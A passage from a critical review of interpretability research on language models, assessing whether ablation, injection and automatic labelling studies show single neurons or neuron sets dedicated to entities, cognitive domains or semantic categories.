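The question contains no name, so the model can identify the person only from the injected neuron. If the Obama neuron leads to "Michelle" and the Trump neuron to "Melania", the two neurons have opposite effects on the same question, and neither facts that are easily disrupted nor a difficult question can explain the difference. This is the closest the study comes to a double dissociation, but it shows what the neurons can do when activated, not whether the model normally depends on them.

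For each entity, the researchers tried nine levels of amplification, from 1 to 200, and reported the best result, which they acknowledge is optimistic. This can't explain most of the gap, however, because even nine independent attempts, each with a 1.8 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one success only about 15 per cent of the time.

A bigger doubt is what the cell contributes. It might give the model access to facts about Obama, or it might just make every word associated with him more likely, so that "Michelle" reaches the top five whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace. Yona and colleagues concede that a score based only on the first token can reflect such priming. To rule it out, they could check that the same injection favours "Michelle" for the first question and "Honolulu" for the second.

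The 109 questions also seem to cover only 79 of the 131 entities. For the other 52, the model could answer neither question even when given the name, so it is unclear what recall the ablation impaired. The recall measure may have detected partial knowledge, since it uses probabilities rather than right and wrong answers.

### The person or the word?

A neuron that fires at "Barack Obama" could respond to the person or only to the letters. To find out, Yona and colleagues repeated the search with different versions of the same name. Most variant spellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and the bureau's full name both led to another neuron, and "Paris" in several writing systems led to a third. At least some entity cells therefore respond to something more abstract than one string of letters.

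The full list of cells suggests that others do not. Three pairs of entities each share a cell: Helen of Troy and Troy, Atlético de Madrid and Madrid, and the Empire of Japan and Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads activations at the end of the name. The supposed cell for Helen is therefore probably a cell for the city or for the word "Troy". Names that end in the same word don't always share a cell, though, as New Mexico and Mexico have different ones.

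Several of the passing cells also have names that are ordinary words or common first names. They include cells for the films *Up*, *Cars* and *Seven*, and six of the 26 people whose cells passed are listed only as David, Francis, Jacob, Paul, Peter and Prince. Disrupting the word "up" could impair answers about the film even if the neuron is unrelated to the film.

The list gives different neurons for Obama, Trump, George W. Bush, Al Gore and Abraham Lincoln, which is evidence against the method finding the same few neurons for famous people in general. Each neuron may still respond somewhat to the other politicians, as CLIP's Trump neuron did to Pence. A cross-ablation matrix of all 48 people would show how much this matters.

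### Weaker results in other models

In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top cell, and 123 cells passed the ablation test. This shows that the cells survive instruction tuning, but it is not an independent replication, because the tuned model started from the base model's weights. The results from other model families are much weaker. A cell passed the injection test here if it restored at least 30 per cent of the answer's normal probability and clearly beat both controls.

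| Model | Cells that passed ablation (of 200) | Of those, cells that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Llama and Mistral, only 5 of the 200 candidates passed both tests. The ablation results are also suspicious, because 33 to 40 cells passed in each of the four models outside the Qwen family, even though the models' success at injection varied widely. We would expect roughly this pattern if about a fifth of candidates passed regardless of what they do. In OLMo, which had the best injection results of the four, ablating the target's cell also impaired recall of the control entity.

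The seventh model, Qwen3-8B, comes from the same family as Qwen2.5, but its results for Obama and Trump were noisy. Yona and colleagues illustrated the effect with London and Paris instead, and say they chose this pair because it separated more cleanly. One clean pair chosen from many possible pairs is weak evidence, as it was with lesioned networks.

The results give fairly good evidence that single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B can steer the model towards particular entities, but much less evidence that language models generally work this way.

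### Why Obama and Trump don't add up to "person"

A semantic neuron taxonomy needs more than neurons for individual people. If "person" is a category in the model's organisation, some neurons should matter for people in general, including people the researchers didn't use to find those neurons. Yona and colleagues don't claim this, and they sorted their list into people, places and so on only to make it easier to read.

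Ablating all the people's cells together, and then all the places' cells, would not test whether the model has a system for people as a category. Suppose a model has a separate cell for each of 100 people and 100 places, and each cell affects only its own entity. Ablating the people's cells would impair recall about people and spare places, and ablating the places' cells would do the reverse, giving a perfect double dissociation. But ablating the cells for all names from A to M would just as reliably impair those names and spare N to Z, and nobody would conclude that the model has a system for the first half of the alphabet. When each cell serves one individual, *any* way of grouping the cells produces a double dissociation.

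The neurons' depth doesn't suggest a category either. Numbering the layers from 0, the neurons for people in Qwen2.5-7B are in layer 2.1 on average and those for places are in layer 2.0. Concept cells in the human brain are similarly mixed, since neighbouring ones typically respond to unrelated things. But Rey and colleagues also mention neurons in the same region that respond to a whole category, such as faces or animals. There can be neurons for individuals and neurons for categories, and finding one kind is not evidence for the other.

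The two kinds of claim even conflict, because stronger evidence that a neuron is exclusive to one person weakens the case for labelling it a "person neuron". If a neuron is active only for Obama, removing it can't affect what the model recalls about Angela Merkel.

### The missing experiment

To test the category, researchers could find the neurons for half of the people and half of the places on a list, ablate each set in turn, and measure recall separately for the people and the places, both those used in the search and those held out. If the model has neurons only for individual people and places, neither ablation should affect recall for the held-out groups. If it has neurons for people in general and the search has found some of them, ablating the people set should harm recall for the held-out people more than for the held-out places, and ablating the places set should do the opposite.

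Replacing each neuron's activation with its average over many names would be closer to removing the neuron than multiplying the activation by −3. The people and places would need to be about equally well known, because Yona and colleagues found cells more reliably for popular entities. The questions about them would also need to be similar, such as which country a person comes from and which country a city is in. Otherwise, a neuron for spouses could be mistaken for a neuron for people.

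A successful result would not settle what to call the category. Landmarks, which are unique but not people, could help show whether the neurons respond to people or to unique things in general, as they did with the left temporal pole. Fictional characters would show whether the neurons require a real person. Names shared by a person and a place, such as Jordan, would help show whether the neurons respond to the person or just the word, since a person neuron should respond to the basketball player but not the country.

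*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a matrix of this kind is practical. It reports how zeroing each culture's neurons affected the model's predictions of texts about every culture. The losses were mostly confined to the culture whose neurons were zeroed, and removing random neurons had a negligible effect.

Liu and colleagues made the nearest attempt at this test for people. They looked for units specific to 11 kinds of subject, as well as for relation neurons. They used unfinished sentences such as "Lincoln has a", so that the model had to rely on the subject rather than a familiar relation. They zeroed the top 3,000 units for each kind and asked the model 100 questions about subjects of that kind. Accuracy fell sharply for Pokémon, superheroes and stars. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it hardly changed for people and rose for presidents.

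Liu and colleagues suggest that knowledge about people may be spread over far more than 3,000 units, or that the units they removed store facts the questions didn't ask about. Either could be true, and backup components could also have compensated for the removed units. Liu and colleagues don't report how removing the person units affected answers to questions about places, so even a large drop in accuracy on people would have been only half of a double dissociation.

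## Do large sets of neurons separate more cleanly than single neurons?

If a model spreads an ability over thousands of neurons, a search for one Obama neuron or a few agent neurons could miss most of them. Removing a larger set might disable more of these neurons, including some of the backups that compensate when a single neuron is removed. But a larger set is more likely to include neurons that other abilities depend on. Four studies have tested large sets, for divisions ranging from language versus reasoning to the idea of a tipping point versus the subject of ecology.

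### A language test borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas with a "localiser", a short experiment in which people in a scanner read sentences and strings of made-up words. Areas that respond more to the sentences count as language areas. People with damage confined to these areas have serious trouble with language, but can often still do arithmetic, reason and understand what other people believe.

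In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same test, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They selected the 1 per cent of units that most reliably responded more strongly to the sentences than to the non-words. These units are entries in the residual stream after each layer, not feed-forward neurons. Llama 3 8B has 131,072 such units, so its "language network" contains about 1,300.

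Zeroing these units badly damaged all ten models tested. Mistral 7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but with the units zeroed it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Zeroing the same number of random units left the normal continuation intact. On three language benchmarks, zeroing just 0.125 per cent of the units clearly lowered scores, while zeroing random units made little difference.

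Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, argue that this damage may have little to do with language. Language models have a few outlier units whose activations are up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer, and even storing these values imprecisely can ruin a model. The random control would rarely reveal this problem, because a random 1 per cent of units has only a 1 in 100 chance of including any particular outlier. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a statistic that accounts for variability, so a large activation alone would not get a unit selected. But an outlier that consistently responded a little more to sentences could still be selected, and zeroing it might disrupt everything the model does.

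Even if the units serve language, the experiment shows only half of a double dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand a question, so it fails every task posed in words. The other half would require units whose removal impairs reasoning but spares language. The team looked for reasoning units by comparing 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones, then tested the models on 4,914 mathematics questions. They expected the ablation to do more harm on harder questions, but it did so in only three of ten models.

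They also looked for units that handle other people's beliefs, by comparing ten stories about a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. They found suitable units in four of ten models. Each of these two experiments tested an ability with only one benchmark, so neither could show that the units' effects were specific to that ability.

### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues tested a similar division with a different method. Their "formal" tasks require a model to get the form of language right, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" or forming the plural of the made-up word "trult". Their "functional" tasks require knowledge or reasoning, such as naming the capital of France or remembering which box contains an apple. They studied five tasks of each type in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

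For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. The circuits consisted of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. To test a circuit, they replaced the values everywhere outside it with those from an altered input, such as "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is" instead of "are". The average circuit size ranged from 0.4 to 4.75 per cent of a model's connections, depending on the task.

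Overlap here is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number in either. It was 0.43 for two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. The grammar circuits were therefore almost as different from each other as from the reasoning circuits, which is evidence against a single grammar network.

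Hanna and colleagues found a division between formal and functional tasks when they ran one task's circuit on another task. On a faithfulness scale where 1 matches the whole model and 0 matches the altered input, the median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two types. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, every formal task was separated from the functional ones.

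The separation is consistent but weak, since a circuit that recovers at least 85 per cent of performance on its own task typically recovers only about 11 per cent on another formal task. Hanna and colleagues suggest that formal tasks share a pool of mechanisms, and that different combinations of these can solve the same task. They note that this flexibility is evidence against strict modules, where a task needs one particular part.

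Running a circuit alone is also the reverse of a lesion. It tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and a circuit can fail because it lacks just one essential part. These circuits also cannot show which neurons two tasks share, because every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward blocks. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with smaller units, but these were entries in the blocks' outputs and the token embeddings, not the neurons inside the blocks.

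### Forty-six tasks in six large models

In August 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues reported a much larger experiment on feed-forward neurons in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

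Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". For each neuron, Han and colleagues calculated

score = (*a* − *a*′) × *g*

where *a* and *a*′ are its activations on the two versions and *g* is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the activation. A neuron scores highly if it distinguishes the two versions and the model's answer depends on it. For each task, they took the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

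The overlap, measured as in the circuit study, averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If each set contained 2,000 neurons, two sets would share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains, while two random sets would share about two. The sets for different domains can therefore be distinguished, but they still overlap. A clustering method that did not use the domain labels recovered nearly the same four groups.

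Han and colleagues then ablated the neurons chosen for one task and tested the model on a different task. To ablate a neuron, they replaced its activation with its value on the altered version of the test problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table gives the results by domain.

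| Domain (number of tasks) | Overlap within / across domains (%) | Own neurons ablated, loss on own domain (points) | Own neurons ablated, loss on other domains (points) | Other domains' neurons ablated, loss on own domain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (8) | 9.9 / 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Formal reasoning (20) | 14.2 / 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.01 | 1.91 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 12.7 / 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.14 | 4.22 |
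| Social reasoning (9) | 8.6 / 3.0 | 7.9 | 1.99 | 3.72 |

The overall average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning. The 20 formal tasks account for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain, and they have the largest losses. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points.

Separation was weakest for social reasoning. Disrupting social neurons hurt social tasks more than other tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074). The difference between the effects of disrupting social neurons and other neurons on social tasks was also not significant (*p* = 0.146).

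### Why this comes closest to a full matrix

Testing every task's neurons on every other task gives a cross-ablation matrix with 2,070 off-diagonal cells. Liu and colleagues' matrix for factual relations had only 132, and each of its categories was a single relation. Han and colleagues have several tasks per domain, so they can find neurons with one task and test them on another in the same domain. For example, they can choose neurons for subject-verb agreement, then test whether a model without them can still choose between "herself" and "himself".

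This largely removes the problem that choosing the top neurons for each category can guarantee a crossover, because choosing neurons for verb agreement doesn't ensure that they also matter for pronouns. Han and colleagues also shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times to see whether arbitrary groups of tasks would separate as well. In each of the six models, the real domains separated better than almost all the shuffled ones.

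The evidence for a double dissociation is strongest between language and formal reasoning. Ablating language neurons lowered scores on language tasks by 20.4 points and on other tasks by less than half a point on average. Ablating formal neurons lowered scores on formal tasks by 32 points and had little effect on language.

The averages don't show whether social and physical reasoning separate cleanly. Social tasks lost 7.9 points when social neurons were ablated, and an average of 3.72 points when neurons from each of the other three domains were ablated. Ablating physical neurons could also have caused a 7.9-point loss if the other two domains averaged only 1.63. The individual cells of the matrix would settle this.

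Some tasks within a domain are also very similar. Eight of the arithmetic tasks are four kinds of calculation, each written once in digits and once in words. Three language tasks test whether "this" or "these" matches a noun, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which includes two solved examples. High neuron overlap between such tasks is less surprising than high overlap between, say, arithmetic and code. But Han and colleagues report that arithmetic and code also share many more neurons than arithmetic and physical reasoning do.

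### Other explanations for the four domains

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with mean and zero ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, to check that the result did not depend on swapping in misleading values. The table shows the percentage-point loss in the neurons' own domain, with the average loss in other domains in brackets.

| Domain | Value from altered problem | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
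| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

With mean ablation, the sets still separate, but the losses shrink by more than half, and ablating the physical or social neurons lowers performance in their own domain by less than 2 points. These neurons can push the model towards a wrong answer much more easily than removing them can stop it from finding the right one. The results are better evidence that different neurons carry the relevant information for different domains than that a model depends heavily on any of these sets.

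The pattern could also come from the prompts alone. Han and colleagues ran the overlap analysis on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The model got both versions of a problem right for 77 per cent of the language pairs. For the reasoning pairs it managed only 3 to 9 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Even so, the sets of neurons for tasks in the same domain overlapped 2.67 times as much as those for tasks in different domains. Without the language tasks, that ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant.

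GPT-2's results make it unlikely that the prompts would produce four clear domains in just any model. They are weaker evidence about large models, which represent subject matter and answer format better than GPT-2 does and might group the tasks by either. To test the influence of subject matter, Han and colleagues tried to recover the four domains from the similarity of the prompts, measured by shared vocabulary and by three kinds of learned representation of meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect recovery, the neurons scored 0.78, shared vocabulary scored 0.12, and the best measure of meaning, which compares whole sentences, scored 0.39.

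Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted, whichever measure the researchers used. But the effect of domain was much smaller after controlling for the meaning of whole sentences (0.14) than after controlling for vocabulary (0.38). Subject matter may therefore explain part of the pattern, though probably not all of it.

The format of the answer is harder to rule out as an explanation. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token before the answer, where a neuron that promotes numbers could matter for many arithmetic problems without helping to compute the answer. But sums in digits and sums in words shared many neurons even though their answers differ in form ("3" and "three"), which suggests that format is not the whole explanation.

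### Larger sets separate less cleanly

Han and colleagues also varied the size of the sets. With the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them. With the top 5 per cent, it was only 1.4 times as large (14.1 against 10.2 per cent). Ablations in Qwen2.5-32B showed a similar change. Removing the smallest sets lowered scores by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 on other domains, while removing the largest lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6. Ablating larger sets therefore does more damage and widens the gap in points, but a larger share of the damage falls on other domains.

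This may explain why the circuit study found so little evidence of a grammar network. Its median overlap was also about 1.4 times as large between formal tasks as between formal and functional ones (0.15 against 0.11). A circuit has to include almost everything a task requires, so it contains general-purpose parts that the top 0.1 per cent of neurons can leave out. The matching ratios could be a coincidence, since the two studies used different models and units, and Han and colleagues used more tasks that closely resembled each other.

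A set of neurons can be too small or too large to separate abilities cleanly. A single neuron may support only a small part of an ability, but a set containing 5 per cent of a model's neurons affects many other abilities too. The best size probably depends on the category, and researchers who report only one size may have chosen an unusually favourable one.

### Domains of processing or categories of meaning?

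The four domains describe what the model has to do with a text, such as add, make a verb agree or predict how somebody feels, while the categories of a semantic neuron taxonomy, such as agents and people, describe what the text is about. In "Ravi dropped a hollow rubber duck into the bath tub water", Ravi is an agent and a person, and the model has to predict whether the duck floats. In "Ali just won the competition", Ali is also a person, but the model has to infer an emotion. A person neuron might respond to both names even though the sentences belong to different domains.

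Han and colleagues' method would also tend to miss such a neuron. The two versions of the second problem are "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition". If a neuron responds equally to Ali in both, *a* − *a*′ is zero, so its score is zero too, however much the model depends on it. Comparing similar problems removes whatever they have in common. This helps isolate the computation behind an answer but is unsuitable for finding neurons for persons or roles.

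The study therefore gives good evidence that large models use partly different neurons for different kinds of processing. Its results are compatible with the existence of agent neurons and person neurons but aren't evidence for either. To test those categories in the same way, researchers would need several tasks about agents and several about locations, all requiring processing as similar as possible.

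### Silencing the tipping point

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (David Nordfors, November 2026) studies something closer to categories of meaning. Nordfors claims that language models store patterns of relationships separately from the subjects in which they occur. One of these "archetypes" is the tipping point, where a small change pushes a system, such as an ecosystem, a legislature or a cell, into a new state.

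Nordfors names Teuber and describes the experiment as an implementation of the double dissociation. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, read a short text and had to name its pattern and subject. Setting the tipping-point neurons to zero was supposed to make the model name the wrong pattern but the right subject, and setting the subject neurons to zero was supposed to do the reverse.

Each set contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, or about 4 per cent of the model's 1.1 million. Nordfors ranked neurons by how much they contribute to an archetype or subject, and took the top ones in each layer until they carried about half of the total weight. The contributions come from a method "not described here", so other researchers can rerun the test with the released sets but cannot build a set for a new category or check whether the search favoured the result. Nordfors reports that very few neurons serve only one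 archetype or subject, so the claim is about separable sets, not single-purpose neurons.

The paper presents 14 texts in which zeroing an archetype's neurons changed the model's answer about the pattern but not its answer about the subject. The archetypes are the tipping point, winner takes all, spontaneous synchronisation and precommitment. Two of the texts are in Chinese and Japanese, and the rest are in English. Zeroing at least as many random neurons changed neither answer in any of the 14. On ten of the English texts, Nordfors also zeroed the neurons for a different archetype, and the model's answer about the pattern was still correct. This is a stricter control than random neurons because those neurons also contribute strongly to a pattern.

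The reverse test covers only two texts, both about tipping points. With the ecology neurons silenced, the model assigned a text about a collapsing ecosystem to biophysics but still called the pattern a "critical phenomenon". With the politics neurons silenced, it assigned a text about a deadlocked legislature to the physics of glass. That text compares legislators to grains that can pour or jam, so a model that missed the politics would naturally read it as physics.

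### When does an answer count as spared?

The model's answers separate less cleanly than the labels "lost" and "kept" suggest. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, the model named the subject of the ecosystem text as "Ecological Nonsense" and said that the mechanisms and terms in the text do not exist in real ecology. The intact model had explained the same text sensibly. Nordfors counts the subject as kept because the answer is still closest to ecology. But the model could no longer make sense of an ordinary description of an ecosystem, which looks like damage to more than one pattern.

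Some of the "lost" patterns are also only partly lost. One text describes a server for physics papers that attracts more authors as it attracts more readers. The intact model's answer was "network effects", and it mentioned a self-reinforcing cycle. With the winner-takes-all neurons silenced, the answer was a "self-feeding loop" in which visibility leads to more posting. The new answer leaves out the dominance of one server but still describes much of the same process.

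Nordfors scored each answer by assigning it to the nearest group in a space of meanings. This rule is consistent, but it turns a gradual change into a yes or no, as a threshold did for the six neurons that served two concepts. Measuring how far each answer moved would show whether the pattern was damaged much more than the subject. Readers who did not know which neurons were silent could also judge whether the explanations were still correct.

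### What can chosen cases support?

Nordfors states that the displayed texts are a selection. The test ran on every text, and on most of them silencing the archetype's neurons changed the pattern while silencing random neurons did not. It was "less common" for the subject to be spared as well, and the displayed texts are those where it was. A spared subject is what distinguishes a dissociation from general damage, so readers most need to see the texts that the selection leaves out.

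If a lesion made a model fail to name the pattern in 70 of 100 texts and the subject in 60, and the two failures were independent, the model would lose only the pattern in about 28 texts (0.7 × 0.4 × 100) and only the subject in about 18 (0.3 × 0.6 × 100). A researcher could display 14 texts of either kind and make the same lesion look specific to patterns or to subjects. Selecting texts this way carries the same risk as picking striking cases from many lesions.

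A complete report would give four counts for each set: texts where the model lost both answers, only the pattern, only the subject, or neither. Nordfors has released the sets, texts and code, so other researchers should be able to produce these counts.

Studies with much better data also show selected examples. Han and colleagues illustrate their "double dissociation" with one question about a rubber band left in a hot car. Qwen2.5-32B made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right without its language neurons, and wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong without its physical reasoning neurons. To make the effects visible in a single answer, they zeroed the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, although domains separated least cleanly at 5 per cent in their tests. Their averages over 2,070 pairs of tasks do not depend on this example, but examples are most of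 the evidence in Nordfors's paper that the model can lose a pattern and keep the subject.

Nordfors calls the paper a "proof of existence", which is a legitimate aim because one clear case can refute a theory that rules it out, as KF's memory did. The 14 texts show that a model can lose the name of a pattern while keeping the name of the subject, but few researchers would have denied this. The texts give much weaker support for the idea that the model stores patterns apart from subjects in general, and almost none for Nordfors's further suggestion that this arrangement is the mechanism of a language model's intelligence.

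Nordfors attributes the damaged subjects to the method of silencing, a "blunt mask" that also removes part of the weight of other patterns and subjects. This may be right, since most of the neurons contribute to several things. But the blunt mask could also produce some of the successes. Nordfors adds that a pattern which survives silencing "says nothing against the archetype". If a spared subject supports the theory, while a damaged subject or a surviving pattern shows only that the mask is blunt, no result of this test can count against the theory.

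## Can an automatically written label name the category a neuron encodes?

Automatic labelling starts with a neuron and uses a language model to describe what the texts that activate it have in common. Researchers therefore don't have to choose categories in advance, as they do when they search for agent neurons or language neurons. It is practical to label every neuron in a model this way. But a description can fit the texts it came from and still be wrong about which category the neuron responds to, or about whether the model uses the neuron for that category.

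### How the labels are made and scored

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short description.
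3. Give another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, only the description, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token of the texts used for scoring.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "The shop closes Wednesday" are 0, 0, 0 and 8. If the label is "days of the week" and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0 and 5, the correlation is 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If the simulator also predicts 5 for "closes", the correlation drops to 0.58.

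Bills and colleagues also used a causal score, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's mean activation)

If replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones changes the output by 0.02, and replacing them with their mean changes it by 0.10, the score is 0.8. This test takes a lot of compute, so the study mostly used the correlation between simulated and real activations.

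Most of the labels were poor. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (less than 1 per cent) had labels that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were "not very interesting". The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower for neurons deeper in the model, and much lower for larger models.

The research organisation Transluce later improved the method. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 5 cents each. They generated 25 descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that scored best. Five descriptions of one neuron scored between 0.01, for a vague phrase about technical information, and 0.86, for word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB". Because these neurons are gated, they labelled positive and negative activations separately. One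 neuron was positive at phrases such as "east coast" and negative at places in the Pacific Northwest, so a single label would have described only half of what it does.

On 100 neurons, the model's labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The human wrote about three descriptions per neuron, while the model had 25 attempts. The score also depends on the simulator, since with one that had not been trained for the task, the model's labels scored 0.38 and the human's 0.34.

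### Weaker activations

Choi and colleagues scored each label on 20 texts that strongly activated the neuron and five random texts. They acknowledge that the labels don't cover a neuron's full range, and that some of the model's behaviours depend on weaker activations.

A label that fits the images that activate a neuron most strongly can miss what activates it more weakly. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labelled neurons in image networks and found that the labels generally fitted the top 0.1 per cent of images, but that the images in the top 1 and 5 per cent began to show quite different things. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron whose strongest activations came from snow and whose weaker ones came from dogs. Labelling methods that used only the top images missed the dogs.

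A label can score highly even when the neuron responds to more than one kind of text. *DUNE* (2026) reports a neuron in a small Gemma model whose label scored 0.93, although the neuron responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

Tigges and colleagues found that weak activations contribute little to a model's average predictions. But if we ablated the snow neuron and tested only pictures of snow, the results would seem to confirm the label, as they would for the neuron for cats and cars.

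### A different corpus, a different concept

A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the source of the texts used to interpret it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 entries of the vector that BERT uses to represent a sentence. These entries are not feed-forward neurons, but the researchers interpreted them the same way, by looking at the sentences that gave each entry its highest values.

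The top-activating sentences for entry 221 from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described people pulling things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each set would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have had nothing in common. The entries Bolukbasi and colleagues examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text.

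They then repeated the exercise with random directions, which mix all 768 entries in arbitrary proportions. Both annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 82 per cent of the random directions and 80 per cent of the real entries. For ten sentences drawn at random, the figure was 14 per cent.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this largely by the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close to each other and have something in common. This pattern is real, but it may be a feature of that part of the collection rather than of the direction.

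Feed-forward neurons may be less prone to this, because their activation function makes many of them inactive on most text. Still, a label such as "person" should hold in novels and online forums as well as in encyclopedia articles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that comparing collections of text can refute a label that fits only one of them, but can't show whether the model uses the direction.

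### High-scoring labels under closer tests

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the best of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the labels did badly. The researchers chose 300 labels at random from those that scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label should cover, and the researchers put each word or phrase in a sentence. The neurons responded to 64 per cent of these (the labels' precision). The researchers also searched a large collection for text that activated each neuron, and the labels covered only half of that text (their recall).

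A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response, so weak activations probably explain some of the low recall. They can't explain the low precision, because when the label predicted a response, even a weak activation made the prediction correct.

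Huang and colleagues show how a label that is too broad can get a high score. The original scoring method used ten texts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can affect the score only if at least one of the random texts mentions 2001. If one text in a thousand does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent.

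Some labels are too vague to test. More than 30 per cent of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Another common form is a general category followed by a specific one, such as "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". This label doesn't specify whether the neuron should respond to Paris, so a taxonomy could list the neuron as either a location neuron or a Shanghai neuron.

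Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labelled neurons carried the information their labels described. They used tasks about numbers, verbs, times and locations, with prompts such as "The capital of Canada is". If a set of neurons carries the location, replacing their activations with those from a prompt about France should make the model answer "Paris". They ranked the neurons by how well their labels scored and swapped the activations of a growing share of them.

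Neurons chosen by their labels worked about as well as randomly chosen neurons for verbs, times and locations, and better for numbers. Neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words in the prompts did much better than the label-chosen ones in every task, so the test could detect neurons with an effect. Labels such as "time" and "location", two of the categories in Griffiths and Musolesi's taxonomy, were of almost no use for finding them.

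These results come from one old model and labels written in 2023, and improved labels might do better. But the newer labels by Choi and colleagues also describe only what activates a neuron, not how it affects the model's answers.

### Good labels for an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the parts of a model that has learned nothing can be given sensible labels. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A language model labelled 100 learned features from each autoencoder and used the labels to predict which words in new texts should activate each feature.

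In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran a trained model but replaced each word's vector with new random numbers every time the word appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the scoring method does not give every feature a high score.

The labels for the random networks were probably accurate. Many of the features responded to a single token, and a random network can preserve the difference between "when" and "where" without having learned what either word means. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activated a feature, because that number rose in later layers only in the trained networks.

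The experiment concerned learned features, not neurons, but a random network could presumably also contain a "time neuron" that responds only to the word "when".

### One label for several meanings

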